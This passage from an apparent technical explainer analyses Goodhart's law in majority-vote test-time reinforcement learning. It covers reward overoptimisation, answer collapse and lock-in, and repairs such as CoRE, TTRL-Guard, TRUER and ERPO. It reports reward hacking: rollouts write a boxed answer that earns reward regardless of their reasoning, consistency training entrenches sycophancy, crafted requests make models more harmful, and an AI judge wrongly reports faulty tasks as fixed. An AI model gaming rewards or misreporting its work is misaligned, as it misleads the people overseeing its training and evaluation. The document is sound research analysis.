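| Certain of one answer for all questions | 1 | Near 0 |

Both trained models earn the maximum reward, although one has gained 12 points and the other is useless. The outcome in step 5 is therefore possible, but whether it happens depends on the other steps.

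### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together. Each has a counterpart in self-rewarded training:

- **Regressional:** The proxy equals the goal plus some error, so selecting for the proxy also selects for the error. If a run trains only on questions with large vote shares, it picks up the questions that the model understands and also those on which most rollouts make the same mistake.
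- **Extremal:** Optimisation pushes the system into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the link between wind speed and height, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer. Low average entropy may accompany correct answers in ordinary responses, but it means nothing in a response that repeats one sentence fifty times.
- **Causal:** Acting on the system breaks the link between proxy and goal. In the simplest case, metric manipulation, someone sets the measure directly, like a teacher who changes test grades. An update that makes the model more likely to write 1 in the answer box raises agreement in the same way, with no change in the reasoning.
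- **Adversarial:** Another agent with different goals games the proxy. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023) analyses the costs of such manipulation when algorithms allocate resources such as consumer credit. In test-time training, anyone who can add questions to the test set can influence which behaviour the run reinforces.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest variant to beat, because someone who knows how noisy the proxy is can discount it. For example, a user with some labelled questions could learn that answers with 90% of the votes are right 80% of the time. A discount estimated beforehand doesn't help with extremal Goodhart, in which behaviour changes sharply, often with little or no warning.

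### A reward model that stays fixed

Researchers first measured the pattern on reward models, which are networks that learn to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Human judgements are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its choices, then optimised language models against the proxies. The true score rose at first and later fell. With reinforcement learning it followed

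$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the true score is β times d. Larger reward models had a smaller β and almost the same α, so their peak came later.

Gao and colleagues also checked which variant could produce the fall. If the proxy X̂ is the true score X plus independent, normally distributed noise Z, then

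$$\mathbb E[X\mid \hat X=\hat x]=\mathbb E[X]+\big(\hat x-\mathbb E[X]-\mathbb E[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

When the noise in the proxy score varies as much as the true score, each extra proxy point corresponds to an average gain of half a point in the true score. This fraction is always positive, so noise of this kind can slow the improvement but can't reverse it. The fall is therefore attributed mainly to extremal Goodhart, as the language model's responses moved away from the kind the reward model had learned to judge.

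Overoptimization can happen without a separate reward network. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train directly on preference data, with half the error of a quadratic curve. The true score doesn't have to fall either. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model earned rewards for surface features of its responses. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, and the responses grew until they reached the token limit.

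A later result limits how much optimisation can achieve with a given amount of human judgement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model responses as having independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. A policy starts out blind to quality and learns from M pairwise comparisons. If it may diverge from its starting point by at most K, its expected gain satisfies

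$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. More optimisation stops helping once K exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and from there it risks overoptimisation. In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A curve in √(ln M) explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best score reached, although for the smallest proxy models a curve in ln M fitted about as well.

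With M = 0, the bound is zero, so no amount of optimisation produces a gain. Majority-vote training uses no comparisons from outside the model. It can still improve accuracy because its starting model isn't blind and, on many questions, already gives the right answer more often than any other. Training can spread and strengthen that knowledge, but on this reasoning the reward adds no new knowledge.

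### A target that moves with the model

Gao and colleagues kept the reward model fixed while the language model changed. They also calculated the effect of retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback k times during training. Under simplifying assumptions, this would raise the final true score by βd ln k, so updating the target helps. Majority-vote training updates its target after every step, but the new labels come from the model it has just changed rather than from people.

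*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* tests the effect of fixed labels by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the original model's majority answers. Training was much more stable than with changing labels, and accuracy was comparable. One reason for the stability is that a model that answers 1 to every question is rewarded only where the original model's majority answer was 1, so collapsing to a single answer no longer earns the maximum reward.

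The moving target therefore explains much of the collapse, but lock-in can happen without it. If the stored label for the restaurant bill is 96, training pushes the model towards 96 just as fresh votes would. A fixed label can even be worse for that question, because training on other questions can no longer change it.

The two settings also differ in how the decline begins. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, divergence from the starting model grew smoothly, roughly with the square of the number of steps. In the majority-vote run on 17,398 problems, divergence and reward both jumped just as accuracy began to fall. A feedback loop would produce this kind of jump, because each gain in agreement makes the next vote more one-sided.

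### How well the law fits each failure

Collapse to one answer for every question fits Goodhart's law well. The reward tracked correctness at first, when accuracy in that run rose about as fast as with true answers, but it later stopped doing so. The starting model had almost never given the same answer to unrelated questions, so its behaviour contained no evidence about whether that kind of agreement goes with correctness. This is the form of extremal Goodhart that Manheim and Garrabrant call a change in regime. Metric manipulation describes how the model gets there. Some rollouts correctly derived 68.4 grams of sucrose and then gave 0, and they were rewarded because the reward depended only on the answer in the box.

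Goodhart's law explains lock-in less well. When the most common answer to a question is wrong, pass@1 on that question can't exceed 1 minus that answer's vote share. Agreement and accuracy therefore conflict from the first update, so training has no useful relationship to destroy on that question. Choosing the label by vote is a case of regressional Goodhart, because the vote selects for mistakes that the model's samples share as well as for its knowledge. Training does destroy the link between vote share and correctness across questions, which previously helped identify doubtful answers.

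El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where over-optimising the measure is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. Collapse is clearly the strong form. When accuracy levels off in a run on 30 problems, the average looks like the weak form at worst, but the strong form occurs on each question where a wrong answer replaces the correct one, as 96 replaces 108. They prove that the form depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by extreme amounts. With rewards of 0 and 1, the difference is never more than 1, so extreme gaps can't be the cause here. Collapse comes from a moderate gap on nearly every question at once.

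For most locked questions, training amplifies an error that the model already had. On 22 of He and colleagues' 25 single problems, training only strengthened the answer the model began with. Calling this reward hacking is misleading, because the model never had to find a loophole. "Label noise" is also a poor name, because noise averages out with more votes and the model's preference for a wrong answer doesn't.

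Noise decides the outcome in some runs where two answers start close together. Hwang and colleagues simulated 4,000 such runs, and in 90% of them the lead changed for the last time long before the typical run locked in. They relate this to older mathematical models in which chance events become permanent, such as an urn where drawing a ball of one colour adds more balls of that colour. An ordinary mislabelled example doesn't behave like this, because it doesn't change the label the same question gets next time.

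If the objection were right and training only amplified the errors present at the start, the final error rate would be close to the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer was initially wrong. Collapsed runs end with far more errors than that, so amplification alone can't explain the collapse.

Another defence of test-time training is that training on a few questions soon brings the reward to its maximum, after which learning stops and little harm follows. This is partly correct when compared with plain voting. A vote before training would also have given 96 for the restaurant bill, so a user whose run ends on 96 has not lost a correct answer. The user has lost the warning that only 40% of rollouts agreed. The harm grows if the operator keeps the weights, or if training on other questions changes the most common answer to a question from right to wrong.

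### Agreement on anything

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes that strong optimisation pushes a model into "the null space of the proxy evaluator", meaning changes in behaviour that the evaluator can't detect. Under majority voting, a change in the winning answer is one of these, because the reward is the same whether 96 or 108 wins the vote.

The same indifference applies to behaviour other than mathematics. Khattar, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, mixed harmful requests into the AMC problems on which they ran TTRL for 250 steps. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and three collections of requests. Training on mathematics alone left the rate of harmful answers roughly where it had been. With the requests mixed in, the behaviour that already prevailed usually became stronger:

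| Starting behaviour | After TTRL on the mixed questions |
|---|---|
| Qwen gave harmful answers to 22% or 40% of requests, depending on the collection | The rate fell |
| Qwen gave them to over 80%, Llama to over 90% | The rate stayed high or rose slightly |
| Llama gave them to about 1% | The rate stayed near 1% |

Training increased refusals more than compliance, which Khattar and colleagues attribute to the program using the last token of each response as its vote. Refusals tend to end in the same stock phrases, so their votes match, while harmful answers differ and split the vote. Training made the models safer in these cases because refusals are worded alike; the reward did not depend on whether they were harmless. However, training on requests that Khattar and colleagues wrote to exploit the method made both models more likely to give harmful answers.

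Mathematics scores were lower after every mixed run than after training on the mathematics alone. On AMC, the Qwen model's score fell from 37.7% to between 29.6% and 35.5%, and Llama's fell from 10.8% to between 0% and 5.7%. AMC has only 83 problems, so the smallest of these drops is about two problems. Khattar and colleagues report no run that mixed in harmless non-mathematical requests, so the loss could come from mixing any unrelated material into the questions.

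Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested the idea more broadly at the UK AI Security Institute. They took 108 models fine-tuned to misbehave in specific ways and applied seven methods that train a model to be consistent with itself. Reward hacking and a general tendency towards harmful behaviour usually decreased. Sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong arithmetic, usually increased, and decreased in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

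Their explanation is that consistency training suppresses behaviour that varies from sample to sample and strengthens behaviour that is stable. They also prove a result about methods that generate several responses and keep the highest-scoring one. If higher-scoring responses misbehave more often, selection makes misbehaviour more common, and more so with more candidates, but the effect reverses if they misbehave less often. The proof also holds with "wrong" in place of "misaligned", which makes it a precise version of step 2.

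Selection explains only part of the study's results. Fine-tuning on the models' own outputs without selection accounted for much of the decrease in the less stable faults. None of the seven methods combined majority voting with reinforcement learning, so the study supports the analogy with TTRL but doesn't test it directly.

### Consistency as a goal in itself

Some researchers want models to be consistent for its own sake. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many failures are invisible when one looks at a single answer. A sycophantic reply can seem reasonable until one sees that the same model gives a different reply to a user with the opposite opinion. They propose scoring groups of answers by a function φ, which is 0 when the answers fit together and −1 when they don't, and training to raise

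$$\mathbb E_{y_1,\dots,y_n}\big[\phi(x_1,y_1,\dots,x_n,y_n)\big]$$

Here the y's are the model's answers to related questions x₁ to x_n. The questions might be paraphrases that should have the same answer, or they might ask about claims that contradict each other, so at most one can be true.

This is a better goal than agreement among rollouts for one question, but it doesn't justify rewarding agreement alone. Pres and colleagues warn that a model can satisfy a consistency score with trivial or unhelpful answers. They write that consistency training "should not operate in isolation", and suggest combining it with ordinary training on external data or rewards, or applying it after that training with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The evidence for relying on the penalty is weak. The penalty delayed collapse by about 40 steps in He and colleagues' majority-vote runs, and in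 Gao and colleagues' experiments it had the same effect on the true score as stopping early.

A known relation between two questions can expose an error without an answer key, but it doesn't identify which answer is wrong. In the restaurant bill example, a $10 appetizer with a 20% tip raises the total by $12. A model that overlooks the appetizer answers $96 both with and without it, which breaks the relation. Changing the answers to $108 and $96 would satisfy the relation, but so would changing them to $96 and $84.

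Someone also has to supply the relation. Pres and colleagues suggest that language models can judge whether answers are consistent, since this is easier than producing consistent answers. That may be true of paraphrases, but a judge that overlooks the same things as the solver would treat the two bills as the same question and score 96 and 96 as perfectly consistent.

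## Repairs that use only the model's own samples

People can rarely supply a known relation between questions, so most proposed repairs to TTRL rely on the model's own votes and confidence. They change the source of the labels, the choice of training questions, the size of the reward or the timing of the updates. The fair baseline for each is plain majority voting with the same model and questions, because almost any training looks good compared with an untrained model.

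### Labels that change slowly or not at all

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* took labels once from the original model's votes and stored them, so a model that collapses to one answer no longer gets a high reward. If 2% of the stored labels are 1, a model that answers 1 to everything gets an average reward of 0.02 instead of 1. But training can't correct a stored label that is wrong.

Co-rewarding, the method of Zhang and colleagues, offers a compromise. One version keeps a second copy of the model, the teacher, whose weights follow the trained model slowly:

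$$\theta_{\text{teacher}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{model}}$$

The teacher produces eight responses to each question, and its majority answer becomes the label for the model's own eight responses. The teacher's weights move toward the model's at a rate set by α, which rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during the run. If the model's weights stayed fixed, the teacher would close about 63% of the gap in 100 steps at 0.99, but only about 1% at 0.9999. If the model suddenly starts to answer 0 to everything, the teacher's majority answers still vary from question to question for a while, so the model loses reward.

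Another version of Co-rewarding uses rephrased questions. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewords each question in advance, so this version isn't purely internal. The majority answer to the original question then becomes the label for responses to the reworded one, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues tested both versions in ordinary training rather than at test time. After training on about 14,000 DAPO problems, Qwen3-4B-Base scored as follows:

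| Source of the labels | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 83.6 | 85.1 | 52.9 |
| Current model (majority voting) | 73.4 | 64.1 | 40.8 |
| Rephrased questions | 73.8 | 75.9 | 43.8 |
| Slowly updated teacher | 77.8 | 91.9 | 48.5 |

The teacher helped much more than the rephrasing, which still collapsed on DAPO. With rephrasing, a model can still earn the full reward by answering 0 to both wordings of every question.

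Updating the teacher also helps. When Zhang and colleagues froze the teacher in a run with Qwen3-8B-Base, the GSM8K score fell from 94.0 to 88.4, below the 91.7 of plain majority voting. Label accuracy stayed almost flat with the frozen teacher and rose steadily with the updated one. Under majority voting, it rose briefly and then fell to nearly zero. Feedback from the trained model can therefore improve the labels as well as ruin them, and the slowly updated teacher keeps some of the benefit.

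Rephrasing did less well in a test-time comparison by Weiqin Wang, Yile Wang and colleagues (2025). On Qwen3-8B, the rephrasing version averaged 52.5 over four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 58.2 for TTRL. Their paper shares the title *Beyond Majority Voting* with Wu and colleagues' work on self-reflection.

### Training only where the votes agree

Another way to avoid bad labels is to leave out the questions most likely to have them. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B avoided collapse when trained on only the easiest third of DAPO. The paper selects these questions either by the original model's success rate, which requires true answers, or by the vote share of its most common answer, which doesn't. With either selection, the model did about as well as one trained with true answers on all of DAPO. A subset chosen with Qwen2.5-Math-7B also kept the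 larger Qwen3-14B-Base stable for the same number of steps.

These were ordinary training runs, where leaving out two thirds of the problems does little harm. A test-time user still needs answers to the questions left out. Training never rewards a wrong majority answer on those questions, but the model's answers to them can improve only through what it learns from the easy ones.

*What If Consensus Lies?* keeps every question but rewards the most common answer only when it wins clearly. Its method, selective-complementary learning, is designed to handle narrow wins among scattered answers. It counts the leading answer as correct only if that answer has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the next by more than 12.5 percentage points. It also penalises answers that have less than 12.5% of the votes and come from responses with above-average entropy, since such answers are usually wrong.

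The weaker model from earlier produced 12 rollouts ending on 96, 10 on the correct $108 and 42 on other totals. TTRL would make 96 the label, although it has only 19% of the votes. Selective-complementary learning would assign no positive label.

With 32 votes per question, the filter raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over five benchmarks from 41.6 under TTRL's plain voting to 49.3. Most of the gain came from Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems on which TTRL peaked at 14.5 and then declined, while training with the filter reached 41.6. The average gain on the other four benchmarks was 2.8 points.

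### Grading agreement instead of counting votes

A plain vote ignores how the rollouts reached their answers. Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, treat the 64 rollouts for a question as a network in which rollouts with the same final answer support one another. The strength of the support between rollouts i and j is

$$A_{ij}=\kappa+(1-\kappa)\,\frac{1+\cos(h_i,h_j)}{2}$$

if their answers match, and zero otherwise. The vector h records which short character sequences appear in a rollout's reasoning, so the cosine measures how similar two texts are. The constant κ is 0.1. These vectors have no negative entries, so the cosine lies between 0 and 1 and the support between 0.55 and 1.

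CoRE gives every rollout an equal starting weight of 1/64. In each round, it multiplies a rollout's weight by the support that rollout gets from the others, relative to the average. Large groups of similar solutions gain weight and the rest lose it, until one answer has nearly all the weight and becomes the label. A rollout's reward then depends on how strongly the winning group supports it, so a solution that resembles the others in the group gets a higher reward than one that reached the same answer by an unusual route. CoRE also gives questions with a more cohesive winning group more influence on the update.

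Because the weights start equal, larger groups have a head start. Mehrish and Vascon derived the condition under which a correct minority of n rollouts beats a wrong group of m:

$$c_{\text{right}}>\frac{m-1}{n-1}\;c_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here c is the typical support between two rollouts in a group. If 26 rollouts end on the wrong answer, 96, and 19 on the correct answer, 108, the correct solutions must support one another 25/18, or 1.39, times as strongly as the wrong ones for 108 to win. With 24 wrong rollouts and 8 correct ones, the factor is 3.3. Support ranges only from 0.55 to 1, so the ratio cannot exceed about 1.8, and similarity alone cannot make a heavily outnumbered answer win.

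CoRE therefore also weights each rollout by confidence, measured as the average log-probability of its tokens. If the correct rollouts have confidence higher by δ, the required factor is multiplied by about e^(−δ/0.25). For the restaurant bill, with equally similar solutions in both groups, a gap of just over 0.08 would be enough for 108 to win. A gap of the same size in favour of 96 would raise the required factor to 1.9, more than similarity can provide.

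Mehrish and Vascon compared CoRE with majority voting on seven models and six question sets, with three runs each. CoRE gained an average of 21.7 points over the untrained models, compared with 20.4 for majority voting. It scored higher than voting in 27 of the 42 combinations, lower in 13 and the same in two.

CoRE's results depend on the questions. When the models trained only on level-4 problems from MATH-500, all seven did better with CoRE, but on MATH-500 as a whole only one did. With Qwen3-8B, CoRE did 3.9 points worse than voting on AIME 2024 and 4.6 points worse on GPQA. Where CoRE helps, it can also save computation. In three comparisons, it reached voting's final accuracy in 54% to 70% fewer steps.

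Mehrish and Vascon also examined the labels obtained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's samples on 128 level-4 problems. Voting chose the wrong label for about 34 of them. CoRE corrected ten of these but replaced four right labels with wrong ones, leaving about 28 wrong. In most of the ten corrected cases, a group of empty or repetitive responses had won the vote, and these are easy to recognise by their low confidence.

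A more impressive correction came on a geometry problem whose answer was 75°. Eight of the 64 rollouts found it, while 14 answered 35° because they used only one of the two angles in the question. Combining similarity and confidence was enough to overturn the vote, though neither was enough alone.

### Acting before an answer settles

TTRL-Guard, the fix that Lin and colleagues built around the flip rate, intervenes in three ways:

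- **Scaling:** The method reduces a question's influence on the update while its majority answer keeps changing. At a flip rate of 0.6, the influence falls by 30%, and by more if the current winner also has over 60% of the votes.
- **Protecting minorities:** While the flip rate is above 0.3, any other answer with at least eight responses also earns a small reward.
- **Skipping:** If a question was once contested and its leading answer now averages more than half of the votes, the method skips 70% of its updates. It never skips more than a quarter of the questions in one step.

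Suppose 96 and 108 keep alternating as the winning answer for the restaurant bill. TTRL-Guard then makes smaller updates and gives 108 some reward even when it loses. If 96 pulls ahead, most further updates stop, so its share may stay near 60% instead of rising to 99%. The same rule slows 108 if it pulls ahead. The method therefore limits the model's certainty on contested questions whether the leading answer is right or wrong.

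For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the share of questions whose accuracy fell clearly during training (the degraded and marginal degraded groups combined) dropped from 60.2% under TTRL to 28.0%. The drop from 15.8% to 5.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is more convincing, because the Llama run under TTRL probably went unusually wrong.

The gains in pass@1 were smaller. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 82.0 with TTRL-Guard and 81.0 with TTRL. Its largest gain was on AIME 2025, from 15.6 to 24.1, or from about five problems to about seven. Averaged over four benchmarks, TTRL-Guard beat TTRL by 3.2 points on this model, 2.1 on Qwen3-4B and 5.1 on the Llama model.

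TTRL-Guard has about a dozen settings. In Lin and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, accuracy peaked at the values they recommend, and they warn that other datasets may need different ones. A user without an answer key can't tune the settings by measuring accuracy.

### Other refinements

Several other methods correct narrower defects in the vote or the update:

- **SCOPE**, by Weiqin Wang and colleagues, addresses votes that all count equally by weighting each one by the response's confidence. It also splits the responses into subgroups, each with its own label, so that one wrong label doesn't determine every reward.
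- **DARE**, by Du and colleagues, addresses the all-or-nothing reward, under which a close second earns as little as a random guess.
- **DDRL**, which Yu, He and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, addresses GRPO's large advantages for narrow winners by giving every rewarded response +1 and every other −1. It also leaves out answers of middling frequency, which Yu and colleagues found the least predictable.
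- **PC-Dr.DPO**, the variant with pairs of rollouts from the Wang and colleagues who reran TTRL in 2026, matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

Four of the methods have results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same benchmarks. Each cell gives the score with plain majority voting, followed by the score with the repair:

| Method | AMC | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
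|---|---|---|---|
| CoRE | 31.3 → 33.3 | 65.5 → 65.2 | 7.8 → 10.0 |
| SCOPE | 32.1 → 35.2 | 62.9 → 61.7 | 9.6 → 14.4 |
| DDRL | 32.3 → 38.6 | 63.7 → 67.6 | 10.0 → 13.3 |
| Selective-complementary learning | 32.3 → 36.1 | not reported | 10.0 → 21.9 |

All four methods helped on the two small competition sets, but two of the three tested on MATH-500 did slightly worse than voting there. The voting scores in the last two rows are identical to those Zuo and colleagues published, so those comparisons probably combine runs by different groups. Part of DDRL's gain may also come from its final round of ordinary fine-tuning rather than its two corrections. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the corrections raised the average over three benchmarks from 45.9 to 47.0, and fine-tuning on responses that matched the trained model's own majority answer then raised it to 52.9.

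### A wrong majority that passes every filter

All these repairs use some sign of doubt, such as a narrow lead, low confidence, dissimilar reasoning or a changing winner. A misconception that most rollouts share may produce none of them. Suppose 57 of 64 rollouts for the restaurant bill leave out the appetizer and end on 96, five end on 108, and two on other totals. Suppose also that the wrong solutions are slightly more confident, because they have one step fewer. The repairs then do the following:

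| Repair | Effect on the restaurant bill |
|---|---|
| Stored labels | The original vote makes 96 the label for the whole run. |
| Slowly updated teacher | It starts as a copy of the same model, so 96 wins nearly all of its votes. |
| Rephrased questions | If the model skips the appetizer in both wordings, both labels are 96. |
| Easiest third | A vote share of 89% makes the question look easy, so it probably stays in the training set. |
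| Selective-complementary learning | 96 easily passes both limits. The method penalises 108, which has 8% of the votes and above-average uncertainty. |
| CoRE | The correct solutions would need to support one another more than 14 times as strongly as the wrong ones, but the ratio can't exceed 1.8. |
| SCOPE | The five correct votes would need more than 11 times the average confidence of the wrong ones. |
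| DDRL | 96 supplies the positive examples. The rarest answers, including 108, supply the negative ones. |
| PC-Dr.DPO | Pairs that contain both answers teach the model to prefer 96 to 108. |
| TTRL-Guard | The winner never changes, so the method neither protects 108 nor skips updates. It reduces the question's influence by 15%, for at most five steps. |

Stricter limits wouldn't solve this, because they would also reject 96 when the restaurant gives the appetizer away.

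Many such questions remained in Lin and colleagues' experiments. Of the 500 questions in MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got 182 wrong both before and after TTRL, and 176 wrong both before and after TTRL-Guard. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the count was 101 with TTRL and 110 with TTRL-Guard. On some of these questions the wrong answers were scattered rather than concentrated on one answer, but TTRL-Guard corrected few questions of either kind.

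## Repairs that bring in outside evidence

When 57 of 64 rollouts leave out the appetizer, the rollouts alone can't show that 96 is wrong, so a repair needs outside evidence. The easiest kind to obtain is a small set of other questions with known answers, and the hardest is a program that can score any attempt at the current problem.

### Labels that choose when to stop

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used their true answers only to track accuracy during the run that later collapsed. Stopping when accuracy on these problems peaked left scores on the other test sets close to their best. Accuracy peaked at almost the same step on every set, so any of them could have been used to decide when to stop.

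This fits the explanation that collapse comes from shared weights, because such a failure damages all questions at about the same time. For the same reason, the method can't detect lock-in. In He and colleagues' run on 32 problems with wrong majorities, for example, a labelled set would have given no reason to stop. All the sets in the early-stopping test were also competition mathematics, so it is unclear whether mathematics labels could show when to stop a run in another subject, such as chemistry.

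### A judge trained on other questions

Labels can be more useful if they are used to train a second model to judge answers. In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) first examined where majority voting goes wrong. They ran TTRL on MATH-500 questions with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and compared each reward with the one the true answer would have given. About 94% of the rewards were correct. Most of the errors were rewards given to wrong responses, and these made up 82% of the errors in the last 15 updates.

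Voting guarantees at least as many rewarded wrong responses as unrewarded right ones, because a wrong answer can win only if it has at least as many rollouts as the right one. Over the whole run, 4,363 wrong responses received a reward and 1,116 right ones missed it, so on mislabelled questions the winning answer had about four times as many rollouts overall as the right one.

The judge is a Qwen3 model with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. For the MATH-500 runs, Shen and colleagues trained it on 130 questions with known answers and kept the other 370 for test-time training. The judge reads a question and one solution, writes a short reason, and gives a score s from 0 to 9. Apart from a small deduction when the reason contradicts the score, its reward is

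$$R = 1-2\left(\frac{s}{9}-c\right)^2$$

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A score of 9 for a wrong answer earns −1, and a score of 0 earns +1.

In the labelled examples, a rule that accepted every majority answer and rejected all others would have been right 84% of the time, so a judge could do well by learning which answers the solver usually gives. To prevent this, Shen and colleagues gave three quarters of the training weight to incorrect majority answers and correct minority answers, which lowered the rule's weighted accuracy to 25%.

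During test-time training, the judge stays fixed and checks one response that gives the most common answer. If it scores the response 5 or more, that answer becomes the label. Otherwise, the judge checks the second most common answer. If the judge rejects that answer too, or if that answer ties with another, the question gets no label and produces no reward-driven update. For the restaurant bill, a judge that rejects 96 and accepts 108 would make 108 the label, although only five rollouts gave it.

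The judge mostly prevented harmful updates and seldom supplied the right answer. Across 92,160 responses, it reduced the number of wrong responses that were rewarded from 4,012 to 1,081, but it raised the number of right responses that went unrewarded from 1,088 to 2,284. Counting repeat visits to a question separately, it replaced a wrong label with the right one 48 times and with no label 357 times. It also threw out a right label 99 times. It accepted a second-choice answer 73 times, and 25 of those answers were wrong. In one of these cases, it rejected the answer 2 and gave the answer 1 the top score of 9, but the true answer was 501, which no rollout had produced.

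The correction can reverse lock-in. One problem was to find the smallest integer x for which √(x − 1)/(x − 2) is defined. The answer is 1, but a common mistake gives 3. All 32 of the model's responses gave 3 after TTRL, but 24 of 32 gave 1 after training with the judge.

TRUER beat TTRL in all nine combinations of model, benchmark and judge. It also takes longer to run, so for five of them Shen and colleagues let TTRL continue until it had used about the same GPU time, not counting the time spent training the judge:

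| Model and questions | TTRL | TTRL with equal GPU time | TRUER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, AMC | 56.1 | 59.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 20.2 | 23.8 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, AMC | 79.7 | 78.5 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH level 5 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AMC | 49.5 | 47.5 | 60.2 |

Extra training time removed most of TRUER's advantage in three rows. TRUER's largest remaining gain is on Llama, where TTRL got worse with more training. But training on the true answers took the same model to 88.2.

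Some of the benefit comes from the judge's size. On AMC, Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.2 with an untrained Qwen3-4B judge and 59.4 with a trained one. Training the judge on labels mattered more when the judge was another copy of Qwen3-1.7B. On AIME 2024, the solver scored 19.0 with the untrained copy, 20.2 with TTRL, and 21.5 with the trained copy. These are small differences on 30 problems, but they fit the concern that a grader with the solver's misconceptions can do worse than a vote.

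### Running programs without knowing the right output

On programming questions, running the model's programs can provide evidence about the question. In *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model write ten test inputs for each problem, without the correct outputs. They added the example inputs from the problem statement and ran 16 sampled programs on all the inputs. A program's score is the share of inputs on which it prints the most common output.

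Running the programs reliably shows what each one does, but the model's own vote still determines which output counts as correct. On LiveCodeBench, 44.2% of Qwen3-4B's programs that agreed with the majority on every input failed the hidden tests, as did 51.9% of Qwen3-8B's. Suppose the task is to total restaurant bills, and most of the sampled programs leave out appetizers. If no test input includes an appetizer, the faulty and correct programs print the same totals. If some inputs do, the correct programs disagree with the majority and get a lower score.

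Low agreement was a more reliable sign. Of the programs that matched the majority on at most half of the inputs, 92% from the smaller model and 91% from the larger one failed the hidden tests. Xu and colleagues therefore use the score mainly to penalise programs. Their method, ERPO, ignores the higher-scoring half of each group and makes the rest less likely. Penalties alone can make a model's output increasingly random, and a simpler penalty-only method soon collapsed this way. To prevent this, ERPO also penalises average token entropy above a fixed limit.

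The table compares the training signals for Qwen3-4B on LiveCodeBench. Pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 samples is right.

| Training signal | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 34.4 |
| Reward for agreement | 27.8 | 30.9 |
| Reward for passing the public tests | 33.8 | 35.4 |
| ERPO | 36.7 | 46.3 |

Rewarding agreement raised pass@1 slightly but lowered pass@16, so the model stopped finding some correct solutions that it used to find occasionally. The public tests come with correct outputs but cover only some of the cases in the hidden tests. Training on the public tests raised pass@1 on LiveCodeBench but hardly helped on three other programming benchmarks, where the average went from 13.8 to 14.3. ERPO raised that average to 25.4.

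Adding tests helps only if they catch the fault. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examines a process in which language models write stricter tests for tasks whose existing tests accept wrong code. A language model then judges whether each new test would reject the wrong program. Running the tests showed that 30 of 61 such verdicts were wrong. The judge reported seven faulty tasks as repaired, but only one was.

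### Recomputing an answer with code

For a mathematics question, a program can sometimes compute the missing correct output. T3RL, the method in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, uses this to change the vote. For each rollout, a separate model, usually a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters, reads the question and the solution and writes a Python program to recompute the answer. If the program's output matches the rollout's answer, that rollout counts as ω votes instead of one:

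$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf 1[a_i=a],\qquad w_i=\begin{cases}\omega & \text{if the output matches } a_i\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The best results came with ω = 5, which gives each rollout confirmed by a program five votes. For the restaurant bill, a correct program would compute (10 + 4 × 20) × 1.2 = 108. If 40 rollouts end on 96, 16 on 108 and 8 on 90, then 108 wins with 80 votes. But if 57 rollouts end on 96 and five on 108, then 108 gets only 25 votes and loses. Counting only the confirmed rollouts would make 108 win, but this did worse in the experiments because the programs are often wrong.

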